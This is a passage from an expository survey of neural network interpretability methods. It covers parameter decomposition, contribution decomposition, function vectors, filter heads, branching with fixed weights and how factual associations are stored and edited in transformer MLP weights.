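Parameter decomposition divides the network's own weights into parts that add up to the original, instead of training a replacement. The first version came from Apollo Research, where researchers had argued that lists of activation features often contain the wrong features. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and looked for a set of vectors that sum to it. They trained these vectors, called parameter components, so that any input needed only a few of them and each involved few directions in few layers. In their hypothetical example, a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. A single component should hold that fact, and removing it should not affect inputs that do not involve the fact.

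They tested the method on three toy networks. In the one from *Toy Models of Superposition*, it found one component for each feature. But every component was as large as the whole network, so the method took a lot of computation. It also used gradients to estimate which components mattered, and researchers had to choose how many to keep. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) points out that gradients are often poor guides to causal importance and that choosing the wrong number produces the wrong components. Its method uses smaller components and trains a predictor of which ones the network can do without. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, compares the training to Jenga, where players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it.

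The smaller parts are rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix takes one weighted sum of its inputs and adds the result to its outputs in fixed proportions. If v contains the weights of the sum and u the proportions, the matrix's output for the input x is u(v·x). The small exclusive-or network computes h1 = ReLU(a + b) and h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1). Its first weight matrix is already rank-one, because it computes a + b and passes that sum to both hidden units.

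Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversary to the method and applied it to a complete small language model. Their training procedure repeats these steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a leftover, so that the total always equals the original. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
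2. Run the original model on some text. A second network takes the model's activations from all layers and predicts a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays whole, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from fully absent to fully present. The leftover always has an importance of 0.
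4. Run the altered model and compare its predictions with the original's. Some of the multipliers are random. An adversary, which is a search procedure, chooses others to do as much damage as possible.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to make the predictions match, while penalizing high importances, subcomponents that many tokens need, and a large leftover.

The exclusive-or network shows why partial removal matters. When a and b are both 1, removing the first matrix completely sets both hidden units to 0, but the output stays at 0, the correct answer. Halving the matrix makes the hidden units 1 and 0, which changes the output to 1. A researcher who only removed whole parts would conclude that the first matrix is unnecessary for this input.

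### Why every combination must be removable

Bushnaq and colleagues require that the model's output stay the same no matter which of the unimportant subcomponents are removed. This is a much stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

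This requirement also rules out the misleading list in Apollo's example, where a layer has one unit each for red, blue, square and circle. Suppose the next layer copies these four values. We can split its weights into four subcomponents that each copy one property, in which case a red square needs two of them. We can also split them into four subcomponents that each detect one kind of object and write both of its properties, so that a red square needs only one. With the unneeded subcomponents switched off, both versions give the correct output for a red square, which is 1 for red, 0 for blue, 1 for square and 0 for circle.

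If the "red circle" subcomponent is left on while the network processes a red square, it adds 0.5 to red and 0.5 to circle, because the input has one of its two properties. The output becomes 1.5, 0, 1 and 0.5. In the version with one subcomponent per property, the activations for blue and circle are zero on a red square, so leaving those subcomponents on changes nothing. Training against many on/off combinations therefore favors subcomponents for properties, which the next layer uses, over subcomponents for objects, which a sparse autoencoder would find.

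An extreme case of the same problem is a decomposition with a separate part for every training example, each built to give the right output on that example alone. Bushnaq and colleagues note that someone could build this lookup table without looking inside the network. Their requirement rules it out. The requirement also lets explanations be combined, so if one set of subcomponents accounts for one input and a second set for another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

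### A decomposed language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Bushnaq and colleagues split the 24 weight matrices outside those tables into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were in use when training ended, and the average token position needed 205.

The table shows the model's loss with different subcomponents switched on and the leftover removed. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

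| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All, at random strengths between their importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| All, at strengths equal to their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important gives a model about as good as the original was after a tenth of its training, so the others must matter for many of the original's finer predictions. The losses look close because a model improves very slowly late in training.

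The adversary reveals a more serious weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far it could move the model's predictions, using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore destroys the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to improve on these results but do not want complete robustness, because an adversary can also exploit random interference between parts that the model is not really using. They do not know how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which removals researchers are likely to make in practice.

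Even a weak adversary changes the explanation of a single prediction. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. When the researchers searched without an adversary for the subcomponents behind this prediction, they found six, which on their own raised the probability to 0.895. Four of them carry information about femaleness forward from "princess", and two respond to "lost" by favoring a pronoun. When an adversary controlled the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, which gave a probability of 0.443 under attack. The six are enough to favor "her", but they do not suppress the parts of the model that favor other words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much published work on small circuits has the same problem, because it tests a circuit only with everything else removed.

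An important advantage of the decomposition over transcoders is that the number of subcomponents it uses depends little on how many it is allowed. When the researchers allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number needed at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly every extra feature, often by splitting one feature into several narrower ones. The decomposition also had a lower loss for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods for the same objective.

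Another obstacle is that fully decomposing a large model would take a great deal of computing. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey propose looking only for the components that process chosen inputs and using one large component to handle everything else.

Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that their diagrams of the princess example do not explain the computation. Each line in a diagram is an attribution, which measures how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on that prompt. It does not give the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagram alone. In the exclusive-or network, for example, we can find the attribution from a to a hidden unit by multiplying a's value by the rate at which the unit changes with a. When a and b are both 1, the attributions from each input to h1 and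 h2 all equal 1, so the diagram would not show that one unit counts its inputs and the other computes AND.

### Read and write directions

The number v·x that a rank-one subcomponent reads is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, as a feature is. Bushnaq and colleagues use this number, scaled by the length of u, as the subcomponent's "activation". The vector u is a direction in the matrix's output, which later parts of the model may read. Each subcomponent therefore comes with two candidate variables, the one it reads and the one it writes. The researchers did not need to start with a list of features, but their method produced a list of directions along with the operations.

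The researchers used this structure to edit the model by hand. Six subcomponents in one matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and hardly respond to the same character elsewhere. The researchers kept the read direction of one subcomponent and replaced its write direction with one that favors the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

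For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank addition to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the manual edit but did worse on text in general. With 947 examples, it did better than the manual edit on both. The researchers also say they picked a favorable case, so the edit is not yet evidence of a better way to change models. It does show that a subcomponent's two variables can be separated, since the model still detected emoticons in the same way while the effect of detecting them changed.

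An experiment with the stochastic version shows that two variables can also be linked in one direction and not the other. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed GPT-2-small, an early language model, using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. A subcomponent in the first layer was active only on "Woods", and suppressing its directions made the model much less likely to predict "golf". But when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still answered "Tiger Woods". A list of variables containing both the golfer and the sport would not have shown that the model uses different operations to link them in each direction.

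In other ways, these methods depend heavily on variables. The network that predicts causal importance takes the model's activations as its input, so the methods do not find the operations from the weights alone. Researchers also name most subcomponents after the text that needs them, such as forms of "to be" or opening angle brackets, so the names describe what a subcomponent reads. To test how interpretable the subcomponents were, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts that needed the same subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. This tests whether the texts have something in common, but not whether anyone understands what the subcomponent does with it.

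The best case for finding operations without first finding the variables comes from attention, where a token's query vector is compared with the key vectors of earlier tokens to decide how much information to take from each. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent in the second layer were needed at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, so examining the texts that need them gives almost no information about what they do. The researchers instead calculated from the weights how strongly the two interact at different distances, using activations only to determine whether the interaction raises or lowers attention. The interaction was strongest between nearby tokens, and removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. We can therefore describe the operation as "attend to recent tokens" without saying what either subcomponent represents.

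But a subcomponent is usually only part of an operation. In the exclusive-or network, each weight matrix needs only one subcomponent. The first reads a + b, the count of active inputs. The second reads h1 − 2h2, which is exclusive-or, and writes it to the output. h2 computes AND using a bias of −1 and a ReLU, neither of which is in a weight matrix, so the subcomponents don't capture it. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose biases in the first version of the method, and no version decomposes the nonlinearities. Bushnaq and colleagues leave the question of how subcomponents interact at nonlinearities to future work. For now, parameter decomposition gives only the linear parts of a network's operations and the directions they connect.

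Bushnaq and colleagues also noticed some subcomponents that seemed to perform two unrelated operations, depending on whether the number they read was strongly positive or strongly negative. In those cases, a single direction appears to represent two variables.

### Measuring contributions to the output

Activations can also provide evidence about computation if researchers combine them with the units' effects on the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measure a unit's contribution, which depends on what the unit responds to and how it affects the output. The simplest version multiplies a unit's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. When both inputs to the exclusive-or network are 1, the hidden activations are 2 and 1, but the contributions are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × (−2)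 = −2. The activations alone would not show that the two units oppose each other. A variable that the network ignores, like the tense in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments, should contribute almost nothing, even if a probe can easily find it.

Melander and colleagues used a more stable version, in which the contributions add up to the output. They ran 50,000 photographs through ResNet-50, an image classifier, and calculated how much each channel contributed to the classifier's top answer. A channel is a set of units that apply the same weights at different places in the image. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations, and it found groups of channels, called modes, that tend to act together.

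The modes matched the object classes in the photographs better than activation-based modes did, especially in the middle layers, although the autoencoder had no access to the class labels. They were also better targets for intervention. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen using the two modes most relevant to the class "black widow", greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. Removing channels worked less well in a vision transformer, possibly because the researchers treated its tokens like positions in an image.

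Contributions are a better guide than activations to which variables a network uses, but they do not show how it uses them. Each contribution is a single number that summarizes everything that happens between a unit and the output. Its value also depends on the chosen output, so the same unit could contribute differently to another answer. Contribution decomposition therefore selects variables by their use, but researchers still have to find the operations between them from the weights.

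### Separating tasks by removing activations

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, start from tasks they already know a network performs. They look for one part of its activation space that supports task A and another that supports task B, with a remainder for everything else. In the strictest version, each part must consist of whole units. In a looser version, they can rotate the space first, and in the loosest, they can apply almost any reversible linear change of coordinates.

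Saha and colleagues test a division by removing each part in turn. Neuroscientists use the same logic when damage to one brain region impairs one ability and damage to another impairs a different one, a pattern called a double dissociation. The score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops. If the intended drops are 60 and 50 percentage points and the unintended ones are 5 and 10, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Negative scores count as zero.

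They trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step, on 11 tasks. One task was to point away from a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The scores for separating these two tasks depended on the nonlinearity that the network used:

| Nonlinearity | Whole units | After a rotation | After a general linear change |
|---|---|---|---|
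| Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, an S-shaped curve | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

No selection based on single units separated the tasks in the tanh networks, but a change of coordinates did. The search for these coordinates is flexible enough that it might create the separation itself, so Saha and colleagues repeated it with shuffled answers on networks trained for a different experiment. The average score fell from 0.26 to 0.01, which suggests that most of the structure was already in the networks.

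Those networks had to report either the motion or the color of a stimulus, depending on a cue. A single direction in their activations accounted for 77% of the variation in motion, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Removing a 15-dimensional part of the activations, chosen for its role in the task, lowered accuracy on motion by about 39% and on color by less than 4%. The computation therefore relied on much more than the direction from which the variable was easiest to read.

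For image and language models, Saha and colleagues looked for separate parts for an image's content and its style, and for a sentence's meaning and its grammar. They checked whether the nearest neighbors in each part shared the right property. For example, neighbors in the "style" part tended to be different scenes in the same artistic style. This is evidence that content and style are separable variables, but it does not show that the models process them with separate operations. They did not test these models' task performance after removing anything, and they name tests of behavior as a natural next step.

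The method failed on pairs of tasks that share a computation. In one pair, the first task was to compare two stimuli shown together, and the second was to compare two stimuli separated by a delay. The best score for this pair was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. Scores were no better for a similar pair in which one task added a cue about which stimuli to attend to. We would expect these failures if a single comparison operation serves both tasks, since removing the activations it needs would impair both. But we cannot identify that operation from the scores, and a poor search could also have produced them.

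## Can a network hold an operation apart from the variables it acts on?

A programmer can write a function once and call it on many arguments, pass one function to another as data, or use a flag to select which of two functions runs. Neural networks have counterparts to all three. Designers build in the first, and training can produce the other two.

### One set of weights, many positions

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across its input. Suppose we apply a filter with the weights −1 and 1 to a row of pixels with brightnesses 2, 2, 2, 7 and 7. It subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor, which gives 0, 0, 5 and 0, so the 5 marks the edge between 2 and 7. If the edge moves, the 5 moves with it and the weights stay the same. We can describe this operation without naming any pixel, just as we can write a subroutine for subtraction without specifying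 the numbers it will receive.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each curve detector at every position in an image, but detectors for different angles do not share weights.

Attention heads apply the same weight matrices to every token in a text. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), which compares heads to the channels of a convolutional network, defines a head by three matrices that turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. At each token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far. It converts these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values.

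Trained attention heads often specialize. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) found that heads relying purely on position or content mostly perform a few recurring operations. Its models solved a task with numbers by repeatedly looking up a position, and a similar task with letters by repeatedly looking up a symbol. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in the language model Mistral-7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token. These operations covered 82.7% of the attention, excluding attention to tokens that serve as default targets. But the paper classified heads only by where they attend, and two heads that attend to the same token can process its information differently.

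Weight sharing separates an operation from its arguments, but only where the designer has chosen to share weights. Most transformers give each layer its own weights, so a head in layer 10 cannot reuse an operation learned in layer 5.

### Vectors that start a task

A language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, up → down, big →", it will usually continue with "small". The weights do not change, so something in the activations must lead the model to produce opposites rather than, say, French translations. In 2023, two groups of researchers showed that a single vector can do this.

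Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models a list of examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →". They copied an intermediate layer's activations at the final arrow and called them a task vector. They then ran the model on a new query with no examples and replaced the arrow's activations at the same layer with this vector. The vector could not contain the answer to the new query, because it came from a prompt with a different query. Across 18 tasks, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. Without the vector or the examples, accuracy was very low.

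Hendel and colleagues also tested cases where the examples in the prompt conflicted with the inserted vector. In one, the examples showed verbs changed to the past tense, but the vector came from a task that changed them to the "-ing" form. The model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to a few attention heads. Their method has five steps:

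1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of one task, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make a second set of prompts in which the example answers are shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
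4. Select the heads with the largest effect across all tasks, and add up their average outputs for one task. The sum is that task's function vector.
5. Add the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model while it processes a new prompt.

The experiment on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, used only 10 of its 448 heads. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating into French.

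| Model | No examples | No examples, with the vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten good examples, so the percentages measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the prompt "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", the vector raised GPT-J's rate of producing the antonym from 0.3% to 67.7%.

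*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found that such a vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples. The heads give more weight to examples that identify the task. For instance, "put → put" could illustrate either the past tense or simple copying, whereas "go → went" rules out copying. In one test that mixed ambiguous and clear examples, the clear ones received 32% of the attention when the model processed each example separately, and 61% when later examples could draw on earlier ones.

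### What the vector leaves to the weights

Todd and colleagues compare function vectors to function references, which let a program pass a function around without copying its instructions. They write that the vector triggers a procedure in the model rather than performing the task itself.

In the task of naming capitals, the same vector is added whether the query is France or Italy, so the vector alone cannot determine whether the answer is Paris or Rome. Suppose the model gives "the" a score of 5, "Paris" 3 and "Rome" 1 after "France →", and the two cities' scores are swapped after "Italy →". Adding a vector that raises every capital's score by 4 makes the model answer "Paris" in the first case and "Rome" in the second. The vector makes the model name a capital, but the link between each country and its capital comes from the model's weights.

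Function vectors do more than favor a set of words. The vector for capitals does favor "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" when sent directly to GPT-J's output layer, as this account predicts. But when Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favored the same top 100 words, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when they are added in late layers, which suggests that several layers of nonlinear computation have to act on them.

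*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six models. The vectors worked best on tasks that a model could already do fairly well without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. The paper concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities and do not teach new ones. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, since some tasks may be easier under any method, but it agrees with the other results.

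A function vector therefore resembles an opcode, which selects one of a processor's operations but does not contain the circuits that carry it out. Researchers have found function vectors but not the parts of the network that perform the selected operations. Hendel and colleagues left open how the model uses a task vector, and Wang and colleagues still list its interaction with later layers as an open question.

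### How far the vectors transfer

Function vectors are less general than an opcode for addition, which works on any two numbers in the right registers. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) combined tasks with their opposites. In the language model Llama-7B, a task vector for changing lowercase letters to uppercase was 91% accurate, and one for the reverse was 99% accurate. A task vector for switching each letter to its other case was only 55% accurate, although the model made no errors when given ordinary examples.

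Dong and colleagues suggest that a task vector works like a single example. In a simplified, linear transformer, one example that maps x to y produces a rule whose outputs are all multiples of one vector. If that rule also maps y back to x, then x and y must both be multiples of that vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the rule twice must return x, so c² = 1, and y is either x or −x. This fits the two combined tasks on which task vectors did well, copying letters (98%) and finding antonyms (73%, versus 83% with ordinary examples). Real language models are not linear, so the explanation remains a conjecture for them.

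The form of the examples also affects the vector. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made vectors for the same relation from open-ended questions and from multiple-choice questions, and found that the two kinds of vector were nearly perpendicular. They then looked for heads that gave similar outputs for the same relation in any format, and summed those outputs to make "concept vectors". The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added each antonym vector to Llama 3.1 70B after the word "salty".

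| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", 56 points | "sweet", 49 points |
| French examples | "su", the start of a French word, 31 points | "sweet", 54 points |
| English multiple-choice examples | An opening bracket, 53 points | "sweet", 35 points |

The function vector thus mixes the relation with the form of the answer. The concept vector separates them, but it generally affects the model's behavior less, and the two vectors come from sets of attention heads that hardly overlap. So the model represents "opposite" in a fairly general way but relies mainly on a less general signal to produce opposites from examples.

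In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) tried to move an operation between sets of symbols. The sets were the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings. The operations were "next", "previous" and "mirror image". For example, Shan subtracted the activations for "the number after 3" from those for "the number before 3". Adding this difference while the model was finding the letter after "i" should make it favor "h" over "j".

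Shan specified 36 combinations of prompt wording, symbol sets and operations in advance, but tested a transfer only when the model, Qwen2.5-7B, could perform the operations reliably. Twelve combinations met that condition in the first half of the data and six in the second. Only one passed the test in both halves, a change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters. It beat both random changes of the same size and changes taken from the wrong operation. This is good evidence that one such transfer is possible, but it is not evidence that the other 35 are impossible, because most of them were not tested in both halves.

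### A selection rule held in a query

In many programming languages, a function called "filter" takes a list and a rule, such as "is a fruit", and returns the items that satisfy the rule. The rule is itself a function, which the programmer passes in as data. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found something similar in Llama-70B.

The researchers gave the model a list followed by a question, such as which item is a fruit. Certain attention heads in the middle layers attended from the end of the prompt to the fruit. The researchers copied these heads' queries into a run with a different list and a question about vehicles. The model then picked the fruit from the new list in 86.3% of cases. Copying queries also worked for people's professions (83.6%), less well for their nationalities (50.4%), and hardly at all for words that rhyme (4.1%).

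In a simplified head with two-number keys, suppose the key for "apple" is (1, 0), for "bus" (0, 1) and for "chair" (0, 0). The query (1, 0) gives them scores of 1, 0 and 0, so it selects the fruit, while (0, 1) selects the vehicle. Adding the two queries gives (1, 1), which selects either the fruit or the vehicle. In the real model, adding the queries for two categories produced a working "either" rule in 65% of cases.

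The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the key, as in an ordinary unit, but the query supplies the weights. Changing the query therefore changes the test the head applies, so a filter head comes closer than a function vector to holding an operation as a variable. The head's matrices still have to put the right information into the keys. When Sen Sharma and colleagues copied a query and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time.

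*On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) trains one network to write the weights of another. The first network receives solved examples of a pattern puzzle and produces a second network that solves puzzles with the same rule. The second network did almost as well on puzzles from other sets as on the puzzle paired with its own examples, so its weights encode a reusable rule. The first network's outputs are the second network's instructions, much as a stored-program computer can calculate part of its own program.

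Llama-70B depends heavily on its filter heads to pick items from a list. Preventing 79 of them (fewer than 2% of the model's heads) from reading the list reduced accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while doing the same to random heads had almost no effect. Accuracy at counting the matching items barely fell, so the model must have another way to count them.

The order of the prompt matters too. When the question came before the list, copying the queries had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was checking each item as it read it and storing the result as a flag. To test this, they replaced one item's activations with those from a prompt where it was the right answer, and the other items' activations with those from prompts where they were wrong answers. The model then chose the flagged item, even though it fitted neither of the questions in the test. The same model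 can thus keep a rule until it has seen the list, or apply the rule to each item as it reads and keep only the results, which leaves no rule that researchers can move to another list.

### Branching with fixed weights

Programs use flags to choose between operations. Suppose a program returns b + c when the flag s is 1 and b − c when s is 0. A network can do the same with weights that never change. If c is between 0 and 10, it needs only one ReLU:

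g = ReLU(c + 10s − 10)

r = b − c + 2g

| s | b | c | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

When s is 1, the two tens cancel, g equals c, and adding 2c turns the subtraction into an addition. When s is 0, the total is never above zero, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the network still subtracts. We can describe the network as having two operations and a flag that chooses between them, or as having one operation on three variables. Both descriptions are exact when s is 0 or 1. Unlike the program, the network also accepts values in between. If s is 0.5, b is 7 and c is 8, the result is 5, which is neither the sum nor the difference.

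The same mechanism could partly explain function vectors. Adding a vector v to a layer's input h changes ReLU(Wh + b) into ReLU(Wh + Wv + b), which is the same as adding Wv to the biases. (Transformers also rescale the input before each step, so this is only approximate for them.) Changing the biases can be enough to change the operation. In the small exclusive-or network, the counting unit and the AND unit differ only in their biases, so a vector that lowers the counting unit's total by 1 would turn it into the AND unit. But adding a vector to the input can't change W, so it can only select among the operations that W allows.

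Attention can branch by changing which token a head attends to. Suppose one head copies c and another copies −c, and each can instead attend to a marker at the start of the text, which contributes 0. If s makes the first head attend to c and the second attend to the marker, together they contribute c. If s makes the first attend to the marker and the second attend to c, they contribute −c. Adding b completes the program. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses this pattern in a transformer with hand-set weights. Each relation, such as "capital of", has a binary code, and in each of a series of layers, one digit of the code determines which of two heads attends to the relation and which attends to the marker. This proves that fixed attention weights can branch on data, but not that training produces this design.

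### Facts stored in weights

Weights can also hold what a programmer would normally call data, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. When a language model states this fact without a source to consult, the information must come from its weights.

Each transformer layer usually has an attention step followed by a block of units called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Mor Geva and colleagues proposed reading this block as a memory. A unit's incoming weights are a key, and the unit becomes active when the input resembles that key. Its outgoing weights are a value, which the unit adds to the residual stream. An attention head computes new keys and values for each text, whereas the MLP's keys and values are fixed by training.

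Kevin Meng and colleagues used a similar idea to edit facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They treated an MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory that returns the value Wk for the key k. To make it return v instead, we can add a rank-one matrix:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k·k)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, while multiplying it by any key perpendicular to k gives the same value as before. Suppose the Eiffel Tower has the key (1, 0) and the Colosseum (0, 1), and that W returns each key unchanged, with the first number standing for Paris and the second for Rome. Changing the Eiffel Tower's value to Rome doesn't affect the Colosseum's value. But if the Louvre has the key (0.8, 0.6), its value changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), so the edit also places the Louvre in Rome. Meng and colleagues' full formula accounts for how keys usually vary,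 which reduces such side effects.

Real models do not seem to store each fact in one place. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) argues against single-location storage. *Digital Metabolism* (2026) describes facts and general reasoning as entangled in the same MLP weights, and notes that a standard transformer has no built-in lookup operation.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, nevertheless achieved a partial separation. They split MLP weight matrices into rank-one parts and estimated the curvature of each, which is roughly how sharply the model's loss rises when that part changes. Weights that the model uses for many texts have high curvature on average, while those that matter only for one memorized passage have low average curvature, even though their curvature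 may be high for that passage. They removed the low-curvature parts from three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and measured how much of its accuracy remained.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

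The edit harmed arithmetic more than factual recall. If it had separated data from instructions, arithmetic should have survived along with logic. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized sums, or that exact calculation may need weights that few other tasks use. The effect on factual recall also varied by type of fact. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%.

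These results make more sense if the edit separates widely used weights from narrowly used ones. A weight that links one key to one value stores a fact, but it also performs a very specialized operation, because it produces an output from an input. Nothing in the weights marks the point where a large set of such links becomes a procedure.
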